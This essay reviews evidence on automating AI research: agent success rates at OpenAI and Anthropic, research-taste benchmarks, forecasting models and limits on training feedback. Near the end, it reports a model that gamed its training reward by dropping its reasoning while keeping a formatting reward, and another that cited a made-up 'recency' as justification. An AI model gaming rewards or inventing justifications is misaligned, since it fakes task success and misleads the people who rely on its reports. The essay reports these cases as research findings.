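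By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human work. Until June, they had run for less time than people worked. The figure counts only running time, though Kahn presents it as more than three days of research output. If three agents each spent a day failing to fix the same bug, they would add three agent-workdays without producing any output. By October, the daily average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

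OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, measuring it in tokens, the fragments of words that language models produce. In January, the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. Every category had grown by August, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the company's main help channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions.

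High-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the output, measured in tokens. This measure understates planning, because a decision to drop an experiment may take one sentence, while the code for its replacement takes thousands of lines. But the small share also seems to reflect a real division of labour, since OpenAI states that its staff still choose the priorities and which ideas to pursue, and make the decisions about expanding, pausing or releasing systems.

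### How often do agents succeed alone?

For the September report, an AI agent examined researchers' sessions with coding agents, judged whether each task had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. This figure counts a one-line correction the same as an hour of help, so it doesn't measure how much help the agents needed.

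The November report gives the share of tasks that agents completed without intervention. The figures below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had done in March on tasks half as long.

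Success rates also fell less with task length than Ord's original model predicts. In that model, 46% on three-hour tasks would mean 21% on six-hour tasks, but the October figure was 35%. Many failures may have little to do with length and result from problems such as an unclear request or missing background knowledge. Researchers may also be choosier about which long tasks they give to agents.

The four percentages allow a rough comparison with METR's time horizons. If we assume that the tasks in the two groups take three and six hours, and fit a Weibull curve like Hamilton's to each month, the 50% horizon is about 37 minutes in March and 2.3 hours in October. It therefore doubled every 3.7 months, close to the 3.6 months in METR's trend. But METR's horizon for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week, roughly 17 times the October figure.

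If those numbers are roughly right, agents are far less capable on OpenAI's real tasks than METR's test implies, but are improving about as fast. The close match in speed is partly luck, since each curve is based on two numbers and the March horizon is outside the range of the data. The factor of 17 is also hard to interpret, because METR times newcomers to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff in one comparison. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, that difference alone could account for most of the gap.

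### Why is monitoring easier than serving code?

Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded alone on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, according to EconoTimes. Monitoring means watching a run, catching problems and getting the run working properly again. Agents succeeded alone on only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs the finished model for its users.

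AI 2027 counts both jobs as implementation, and a superhuman coder would have to be excellent at both. An average across all tasks doesn't show how far agents fall short of that standard in their weakest areas.

The difference could be because serving code has to be fast, work on many chips at once and fit into a large existing system. Some of the successes may also have been easy, since an agent watching a training run may have little to do when nothing goes wrong.

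The main problem is probably not a lack of skill at speeding up code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new Claude model has to speed up a script that trains a small AI model. Claude Mythos Preview averaged a speedup of about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The test has a fixed goal, a small amount of code, and automatic checks that the code still works. The comparison with OpenAI's agents is loose because they are different models, but it fits the critics' claim that success on a tidy task may not carry over to similar work inside a large system.

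### What counts as success?

The September report includes only tasks whose outcome the AI judge could establish, and its graphs exclude uncertain cases. It is easier to establish whether code runs than whether an unclear analysis succeeded, so the results probably overrepresent tasks with clear outcomes. OpenAI also uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

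The judge can make mistakes too. If agents truly succeed at 30% of tasks and the judge wrongly passes a fifth of the failures, the reported rate is 44%. Such mistakes are plausible, since METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the code that passed its tests. According to The Rundown AI, researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for the November report complained of "AI slop", meaning low-quality AI output. Some of that output may have counted as a success because nobody sent it back.

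"Without intervention" also leaves out help the agent gets before it starts. A researcher can spend half an hour writing precise instructions and then leave the agent alone, or write one line and correct the agent twice. Both might involve the same amount of help, but only the first task could count as unaided. As researchers learn to write better instructions, the measured rate can rise even if the agents have not improved. Running several agents at once could have a similar effect, because a busy researcher has less time to interrupt each one.

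OpenAI changed its method between the two reports. It used the updated method for its comparison of March and October, so those figures are comparable. But any difference between them and the success rates in the September report could come from the new method as well as from changes in the agents.

### How delegation changes the measured rate

Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed. Such a change could raise or lower the measured rate. In the invented example below, all the tasks take two to four hours, but some are clear and others are vague.

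| | Success on clear tasks | Success on vague tasks | Share of tasks that are clear | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 60% | 10% | 26% | 23% |
| October: same agents, clearer tasks | 60% | 10% | 72% | 46% |
| October: better agents, same mix of tasks | 90% | 40% | 26% | 53% |
| October: better agents, vaguer tasks | 90% | 40% | 12% | 46% |

The second and last rows both produce OpenAI's 46%. In the second row, the rate doubles because researchers have learned what agents are good at, even though the agents haven't improved. In the last row, the agents have become much better, but researchers give them harder work, so the measured rate understates the improvement.

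OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks to agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that, outside the company, the share of individual users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex who requested at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. If tasks of similar length also became harder, agents improved by more than their success rates indicate.

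But agents also took on more monitoring, which has a high success rate. If monitoring had grown from none of their tasks in March to a fifth, with 79% success, while success on everything else stayed at 23%, the overall rate would have risen from 23% to 34%. That is about half the increase OpenAI measured.

The mix of tasks given to agents could easily have changed this much. The value of OpenAI researchers' agent use has recently been doubling roughly every month (Emberson, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). Some of that growth reflects a switch to more expensive models, but much of what agents did in October must have been work that nobody gave them in March.

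Better agents probably still explain much of the rise. Models improved quickly over the same months on METR's test, where nobody can choose easier tasks for them. To separate the effect of better agents from that of easier tasks, OpenAI could give the October models a sample of the tasks from March, or have agents attempt a random sample of all research tasks, including those that people normally do themselves.

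### What has Anthropic measured?

Anthropic has more direct evidence on vague tasks. It sorts Claude sessions by how open-ended the task is, and the most open-ended group consists of problems with no clear specification, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded at 76% of these in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections.

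In one example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the incident and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that was causing the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

The 76% is far above OpenAI's 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks, but the two figures measure different things. An open-ended question may take a person only half an hour. Another Claude model judged the sessions, and it may miss the same mistakes as the model it was judging. Anthropic also notes that the rates can fluctuate as the workload changes. Task length does seem to matter for Claude too, since Anthropic's Economic Index report, which covers its users in general, found that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take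 a person longer.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) partly avoids the problem of delegation by including work that people keep for themselves. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated each kind on Epoch AI's scale.

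In August, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, weighted by human working time, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none had reached level 5. A supervisor may still correct work that Claude leads, so Claude could lead a task that would fail OpenAI's test of no intervention. Work counts toward the 26% only once it reaches level 4, so a small change in Claude's contribution can add a task's full weight to the figure.

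### Which objections do the figures support?

The objection about reliability has the most support. In October, agents failed or needed help on 65% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, even though researchers had chosen those tasks for them. Such agents could save a company a lot of work, but the company would still need people who can spot the failures and finish the tasks.

OpenAI's survey of 101 people supports the same conclusion. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep frontier coding agents. The Rundown AI describes the headcount question as a trade for three months of access. Kokotajlo's definition of an automated coder requires that a company be willing to give up all of its software engineers for it. The two trades are not equivalent, because the survey was hypothetical and research teams do more than code, but 40% is still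 far below that threshold.

The evidence on messiness is more mixed. Agents' low success with serving code suggests that work inside large systems is still hard for them. But success on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks rose from about 26% to 76% in six months, which is evidence against messy work being a lasting barrier. OpenAI's figures also show rapid improvement on real tasks. They weaken the claim that progress is confined to benchmarks and give little support to the claim that AI improves much more slowly on real work.

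All of these tasks are small compared with a research project. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment closer to the whole job, based on two unpublished AI papers. Each paper's authors wrote out its main questions, and frontier agents tried to answer them with thousands of dollars of computing credit. As the title indicates, the agents could not yet do it. Two papers are a small sample, but the task required agents to test ideas, backtrack and decide what to try next, which a few hours of monitoring or debugging may not require.

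The objection about judgement also holds, since people at OpenAI still choose the direction of research. The interviewees criticised agents' research judgement and said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from the development of GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released later in the autumn. One researcher had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

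## How good are AIs at judging which research is worth doing?

Suppose two researchers each have the same coding agent and 40 hours on the same AI chip. They must choose training text for a small language model from a pool of raw web pages in nine languages, and every language counts equally towards their score. The pool has about 120 times as much Chinese as Zulu, so they have to decide how often to repeat the scarce text and how strictly to filter the rest. The first researcher reruns one experiment with the text in a different order, to see how much the score varies by chance, and then tests one idea at a time. The second changes five things at once and builds on whichever run scored best. The first researcher learns more from the same 40 hours.

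*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this task to illustrate its test of research taste. Taste includes choosing a problem worth solving, designing informative experiments, telling a real improvement from luck and knowing when to give up on an approach. An AI could be good at some of these and poor at others. AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would need to be good at all of them, including choosing problems, which people at OpenAI still do themselves.

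### Taste in the authors' model

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced AI 2027's forecasts with the AI Futures Model, which they present in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In this model, taste multiplies what a company gets out of its experiments:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput depends on the company's coding labour and computing power. Doubling taste is worth as much as doubling throughput but requires no extra chips.

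The median researcher has a taste of 1 by definition. The authors assume that the logarithm of taste follows a bell curve and that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by about 1.5. These figures are based largely on judgement, with some support from a survey of 12 people.

The AI's taste is placed on the same scale and rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, grows tenfold. The company uses the AI's judgement in place of any researcher whose taste is worse. With the figures above, an AI with the median researcher's taste raises the company's average taste by only about 12%, while an AI at the 99.9th percentile makes it 3.4 times as high.

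Nobody had measured how fast AI's research taste improves, so the authors looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that ability rises by about one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute, based partly on the exam results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If research taste improved at that rate, doubling it would take about 40 times as much effective compute.

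How fast taste improves matters most once AI does all the research. Better taste produces better AI, which has better taste, but each further improvement is harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the one before, even without more chips or better coding. This is called a taste-only singularity. In AI 2027's model, each doubling takes about 70% as long as the last, so if the first took six months, the fourth would take about two. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last if only taste improves, so the fourth would take more than ten months. But Lifland is very unsure of these settings, and in 38% of his simulations each doubling is faster than the last.

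A singularity is more likely with Kokotajlo's settings, happening in 51% of simulations with the ones he used in August 2026. He is also unhappy that the model ties AI's taste, or skill at selecting experiments, to its time horizon, and would rather tie it to coding uplift. He guesses that once agents speed up coding tenfold or a hundredfold, their taste should be improving significantly too.

### The case that judgement will lag

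Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Fifteen of them distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Two said that AI can easily produce ideas but struggles to tell the good ones from the bad.

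One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. Experts with decades of experience find it hard to recognise those few, and AI systems tend to learn what is typical in their training data. The student also thought that nobody can identify a field-changing idea in advance. If so, AI would not need that ability to match human researchers.

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and 25 accepted, so the interviewees were not a representative sample. Most interviewees at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated research, and one said that an AI that is really good at coding is almost already very good at AI research. Academics more often expected major obstacles.

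Some also argue that much of taste is tacit. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, a blog post by a researcher who used to hold this view, describes taste as intuition that people develop through long immersion in a community and find hard to write down. *Research is exploration*, an online comment, adds that taste comes from experience with experiments and loses its value as a field moves on, so reading every textbook would give AI only a limited, one-time boost.

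According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Cotra has a related doubt about teams of agents. An AI manager could split a huge project into small tasks, but splitting it well takes big-picture intuition that is hard to turn into explicit rules.

### Designing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn built their test so that coding skill gives no advantage. The AI reads the task, describes each experiment in words and studies the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Twenty-four human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did the same job with the same agent. The standard is the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks.

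An AI's score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain result and the AI needs 20, the AI scores 2. GPT-4 scored 0.03, o1 scored 0.07 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.84. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' scores doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and have doubled every three months since.

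An AI can get a high multiplier with results only slightly better than the expert's, because progress on a task usually slows down and the AI may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 therefore does not mean that its results were 2.3 times as good. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignore chip time and compare only the final results, scores double every 14.6 months and show no acceleration.

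Even so, 2.3 would be very high on the AI Futures Model's scale. Each task had three experts on average. If experts vary as much as that model assumes, the best of three has about 1.4 times the median researcher's taste. That puts Opus 5.5 at about 3.3, close to the 3.7 of a top researcher. The two scales differ, and the comparison is generous to AI because the test covers only part of taste and every task has a reliable automatic score.

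Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much the automatic score matters by withholding it in versions of four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the score, so the lower multipliers probably understate how AI would compare with people under equal conditions. If Opus 5.5 also lost half its multiplier, it would be about level with experts who could see their scores.

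The transcripts show more specific weaknesses in reading results and knowing when to stop. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. It also bundled several training runs into one experiment and usually cancelled experiments only because of a bug, so it seldom dropped a failing idea early.

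Longer thinking may fix some of this. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often predicted results and listed conditions for stopping. Its multiplier was 1.38 times as high as without the extra thinking, but the confidence interval is also consistent with no improvement.

They also looked for new ideas in 540 AI submissions. Most tuned a known method or combined several, and a smaller number changed part of one. No AI or human submission contained an invented component, so the result doesn't show that AI is less inventive than people. Having only 40 hours on one chip may also leave little room for invention.

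### Predicting which ideas will work

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five AI models make such predictions, using 288 AI-written ideas for changing machine learning programs, such as a program that identifies dog breeds. The models saw each idea with the program's code and current score, and predicted the score after the change.

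Opus 5.5 did best. It predicted the right direction for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results (an R² of 0.49). Its performance varied widely by task, with an R² of 0.94 on one and 0.39 on another. There is no human comparison. Half of the ideas were attempts to make the score worse, which may have made the direction easier to guess than in ordinary research.

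Bansal and colleagues emphasise that every AI model underestimated large effects, which is what a good forecaster with limited information should do. At an R² of 0.49, the most accurate predictions would be about half the size of the real changes, and Opus 5.5's were about 0.6 times the size. Opus 5.5 underestimated large effects because it lacked information, not because it was too cautious.

Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea that Opus 5.5 judges best yields, on average, about 70% of the gain from the best idea available. This assumes that the effects of ideas follow a bell curve. If the PhD student is right about the long tail, the best idea may be worth far more than the rest, and missing it would lose more of the possible gain.

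Jaffe and Sherburn also used experiments from their own tasks to measure how well AI models predict results, and found slow progress. The models have closed half of the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score will stay the same and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it in late 2030. Specialised systems may do better. *MLE-World* (2026) describes one that predicts results more accurately than much larger general models and uses less than a tenth of their computing time, so a company could screen many ideas before running any.

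### Choosing a direction

Anthropic tested whether Claude picks better next steps than its own researchers. It selected 129 moments from real sessions, recorded between January and March 2026, in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. Anthropic reports that this judge preferred the proposals from Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51% of the time, and those from Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

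*Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, which gives the figures as 50% and 60%, concludes that a human researcher's taste is no longer better than AI's. That conclusion doesn't follow, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision. In 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the AI's proposal only about 20% of the time. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, about two thirds of the researchers' decisions would have to be as poor as those in the first group for the model to beat them half the time overall.

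The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests Claude is getting better at noticing when an investigation is going wrong, although the judge is from the same family of models and may share Claude's preferences.

Picking a next step is still a much smaller decision than picking a project. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing the larger decision. Ten AI safety researchers scored proposals for safety research, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher clearly preferred one. Other researchers' scores matched that preference 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 matched it 60% of the time, and almost every other AI model did no better than chance.

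Before the researchers discussed the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time, about as often as by chance. Baig and colleagues reached 77% agreement by having researchers discuss their scores in pairs and then keeping only confident judgements with a large gap between the two scores. On most proposals, the experts had little shared taste for AI to match. Nobody carried out the projects, so even the confident judgements could be wrong.

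Some of the AI models' errors may also be easy to fix. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety. Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 69% of the pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed with them on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those 18 pairs, the models tended to focus on how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

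An earlier test, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, judges papers by how quickly they gather citations and reaches the conclusion stated in its title. Citations have the advantage of coming from the whole field, but they also depend on fashion and on who wrote the paper.

### Does taste improve with general ability?

Anthropic suggests that AI may eventually acquire research taste, just as it learned to explain why a joke is funny. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) does not treat taste and software engineering as separate skills.

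TasteVal is the best evidence for this view. Its scores closely follow ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. Since December 2025 the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points of ECI, while Kokotajlo's settings imply a doubling about every 8 points. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model, the chance of a taste-only singularity rises from 51% to 88%, and superintelligence arrives sooner. They call this a naive extrapolation, partly because it assumes AI is improving as quickly at choosing problems as at designing experiments.

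TASTE's results cast doubt on that assumption. Claude Opus 5 roughly equalled the best human experts on the four TasteVal tasks, but did no better than chance at predicting which safety proposals experts would prefer. GPT-5.6 Sol, another leading model on general tests of agents, also scored near chance. A model can evidently be good at coding and designing experiments without sharing experts' views about which projects are worthwhile.

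This is only one comparison, and the tests differ in other ways. TasteVal checks an AI's choices against measured results, while TASTE checks them against opinions. TASTE has 92 pairs, so each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. The evidence so far supports Kokotajlo's guess for experiments that give quick, clear results, but there isn't yet a trend to extrapolate for choosing problems.

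### Can many cheap experiments make up for weaker taste?

Even with mediocre taste, agents might succeed by trying far more ideas than people can. Clark, who works at Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI rarely advances through brilliant insights such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Usually, researchers make a working system bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Clark thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas but may not need to in order to automate its own development, though he expects slower progress without them.

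An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 fits this argument. It tested whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

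The results from Bansal and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many experiments good judgement can save. Suppose a company has 12 ideas whose effects follow a bell curve. Running only Opus 5.5's favourite would give about the same expected gain as running five at random and keeping the best. With 100 ideas, Opus 5.5's favourite would match the best of about 16 chosen at random. So the more ideas a company has, the more experiments it needs to make up for poor judgement. Anthropic says its staff already have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

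Whether a company can afford those tests depends on how large the experiments are. At the price Jaffe and Sherburn use, 40 hours on one chip cost $100, but a test on a full-scale model costs vastly more. *AI 2027* therefore does not rely on brute force. It argued that without better selection of experiments, limited hardware and the wait for results would soon bring sharply diminishing returns. Lifland has since added, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, that a company with a huge amount of AI labour could move to research that needs less computing power.

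Cheap experiments also help only if their results hold at full scale. The Claude agents' result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's production models.

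## Is there enough data and feedback to teach AI research skills?

AI companies teach models skills in two ways. In imitation, a model learns to predict text that people have written, and so picks up some of the skill that went into writing it. This requires records of people doing the task well. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores on its own attempts, which requires an accurate way to score them that takes little time or money. For example, if three of its eight attempts to fix a bug pass the tests, training makes the steps in those three more likely and those in the other five less likely.

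Coding has both data and feedback. Public repositories contain a vast amount of code, often with the history of changes that produced it. Reed (2026) points out in *The Goodhart Singularity* that with code, the text is the work itself. For most jobs, the training data contains only descriptions of the work and advice about it. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Tests can also score code in seconds.

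Mathematics can provide exact feedback. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows. This guarantees that the proof is correct, whereas software tests can miss bugs. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists such checkers, along with software tests and known answers, among the sources of reward behind large gains in mathematics and coding. But a checker accepts correct proofs of trivial and important theorems alike, so it can't teach a model which theorems are worth proving.

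### How far cheap checking takes AI

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, looks at software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Greenblatt estimated that the best public models of March 2026 had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on these tasks. That was around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected about 4 times. Their horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

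Greenblatt gave agents two software projects that would each take one person 3 to 30 years. They did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On such projects, agents can write tests and keep improving the software against them, so a bad decision rarely does lasting damage. He also asked them to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised heavily. Those results were also easy to check, but the agents made only between a few days and a little over a week of progress. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

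Greenblatt ranks tasks by how easy they are to check. In his ranking, AI does best when it can easily check its own work as it goes, worse when a company can score the task during training but the AI can't easily check itself, and worst when the task is hard for anyone to check. He thinks the first drop in performance is much larger than the second.

This ranking gives some support to both sides. Most AI research needs expensive experiments or judgement, so success on huge software projects is weak evidence that AI can do such research. But if AI does nearly as well on tasks that are hard to score as on tasks that companies can score in training, the lack of a training signal may limit its research skills less than critics think.

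### What research records leave out

A model trained on papers learns mostly from finished results. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) uses the term "Storytelling Tax" to describe how researchers leave out failed experiments, rejected hypotheses and abandoned approaches so that a paper tells a clear story. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that adding more papers can't fix this, because they all have the same gaps. It cites an experiment in which language models could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

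Records of failed experiments can be valuable. *Scaling Science* (2026) describes materials chemistry researchers who trained a model on laboratory records that included failed reactions. The conditions the model recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for conditions that human experts chose.

Code repositories preserve some of the missing history. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu et al., 2026) searched about 15,000 papers from four years of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for projects whose code showed how the work had developed before publication. Only 599, or about 4%, had a usable record. These records contain 13,271 research decisions. Researchers later dropped or replaced about 24% of them, so the search yielded only about 3,100 examples of researchers changing course. The records also omit ideas that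 researchers rejected before writing any code.

Public examples of frontier research are even scarcer, because only a few companies train the largest models and they publish little about the choices they make.

### What feedback costs

Reinforcement learning can work without human records, but research attempts are expensive to score. Suppose a company has $100 million to spend on scored attempts. That pays for 100 million attempts at $1 each, which a short coding task might cost, but only 5,000 if each attempt needs a $20,000 experiment. At the price Jaffe and Sherburn use, $20,000 pays for 1,000 chips for eight hours, which is a small experiment for a frontier company. Training also usually compares several attempts at the same problem. With eight attempts per problem, the budget covers 12.5 million coding problems but only 625 research problems.

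It is also hard to tell which decision led to a result. The median project in the data from Gong and colleagues has 15 recorded decisions. If one better decision raises a project's chance of success from 50% to 55%, the company would need to compare about 3,100 projects to detect this reliably by the usual statistical standards. That is over 60% of the 5,000 it can run. Reinforcement learning can use weaker evidence and learn about many decisions at once, but it would still learn slowly.

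Results also take time, a problem Schwarz raised about long software projects. If each experiment takes a week, the company can complete only about 50 rounds of training a year, each building on the last. Running more experiments at once makes each round more informative but doesn't shorten the wait.

Someone also has to create the training tasks. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds them, where an engineer spends about a week on a task that targets a single weakness in a leading model. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) finds that human-made research tasks are too few for stable training, and uses an AI to generate more from public datasets.

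### Do models learn only what companies aim at?

Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open language model Tülu 3, replied to AI 2027 in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He argues that AI gets better at what companies choose to work on, and rarely by accident. When a benchmark becomes popular, companies buy training data that looks almost identical to it, and scores soon rise sharply. These gains come from focused effort, though they can look like a rise in general intelligence.

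Lambert doesn't expect AIs that are strong coders to become strong researchers in the same way. There is no simple way to check research, and he thinks it depends on exploring data, building intuition and sometimes gambling on a large experiment. Reinforcement learning favours fast trial and error against narrow signals, such as a benchmark score. That can improve an existing model somewhat, but he doesn't think it led anyone to train GPT-3.

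Greenblatt replied in the comments on Interconnects that AI 2027 already assumes much of this, because it predicts only a fivefold speedup from automated coding and allows for years of human work on the rest. He and Lambert therefore disagree mainly about how large the gap is.

Companies have also begun to target research skills, and OpenAI has set a date for an automated researcher. If Lambert is right that AI improves at the skills companies target, its progress at research depends on whether they can measure good research well enough to train for it.

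Reed expects an automated lab to optimise the wrong thing, producing models with ever better test scores whose abilities don't carry over to the real world. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Most of his examples come from politics, war and business, where an AI in a data centre can't find out whether it has improved. AI research is less exposed to this problem, because a lab can train a model and see what it does. But the lab still has to choose what to measure, and several experiments on training research skills have run into the problem on a small scale.

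### Do skills carry over from questions with known answers?

AI 2027's defenders hope that skills learned on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest of research. Papers supply many checkable questions, because they report which of two methods scored higher.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from AI papers to predict which idea in each pair worked better, using descriptions without results. On 45 pairs about language models, the paper's system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for majority votes among five experts. It also scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas, some of them AI-generated, so it was not relying only on memory of papers.

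In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on results from public leaderboards for language processing. Tong and colleagues instead trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and year had received significantly more citations, using about 720,000 such pairs.

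All three studies count an answer as correct only if the model picks the same idea when the two are presented in reverse order. A model that picked an idea at random and kept that choice in both orders would score 50%.

| Study | Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Later AI papers | 51% | 77% |
| Mule and colleagues | Language processing, as in training | 25% | 71% |
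| Mule and colleagues | Other fields | 13% | 49% |
| Tong and colleagues | Same fields and period as in training | 70% | 83% |
| Tong and colleagues | Papers from the following year | 72% | 83% |
| Tong and colleagues, computer science training only | Physics papers | 64% | 71% |

The skill carried over well to later papers but less well to other fields. When Tong and colleagues trained only on computer science, the gains in other fields were a third to a half as large as those from training on all fields. Outside language processing, the model from Mule and colleagues did no better than a consistent random guess. Those pairs were probably harder, since GPT-5's accuracy also fell on them by 15 points, but the trained model's accuracy fell by 22.

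Mule and colleagues also saw the kind of failure Reed describes. They rewarded one version of their model for correct predictions and for formatting its answer correctly. Partway through training, it stopped writing any reasoning but still received the formatting reward. Another version sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

These studies test whether judgement carries over between research questions. AI 2027 needs broader carry-over if practice at coding is to produce good research judgement. Lambert mentions one lucky case, in which a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved Tülu 3's mathematics. Greenblatt is doubtful about taste, which he thinks comes mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in the same field. He also thinks pretraining improves perhaps two to three times more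 slowly than AI overall. TasteVal scores rise with models' general ability, but companies may have trained the same models on research tasks, so the pattern doesn't show where the skill came from.

### Can small experiments stand in for large ones?

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the results of real experiments. The model proposed ways to improve the training of a small language model. An automated system then wrote the code for each idea and ran it for 25 minutes on eight chips. Each idea's score depended on how well the resulting language model predicted text, and ideas whose code failed scored zero.

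Each round tested 128 ideas at once on 1,024 chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, testing one idea costs about $8, so $100 million would pay for about 12 million tests. If AI can learn the right skills from experiments this small, cost is a much weaker objection.

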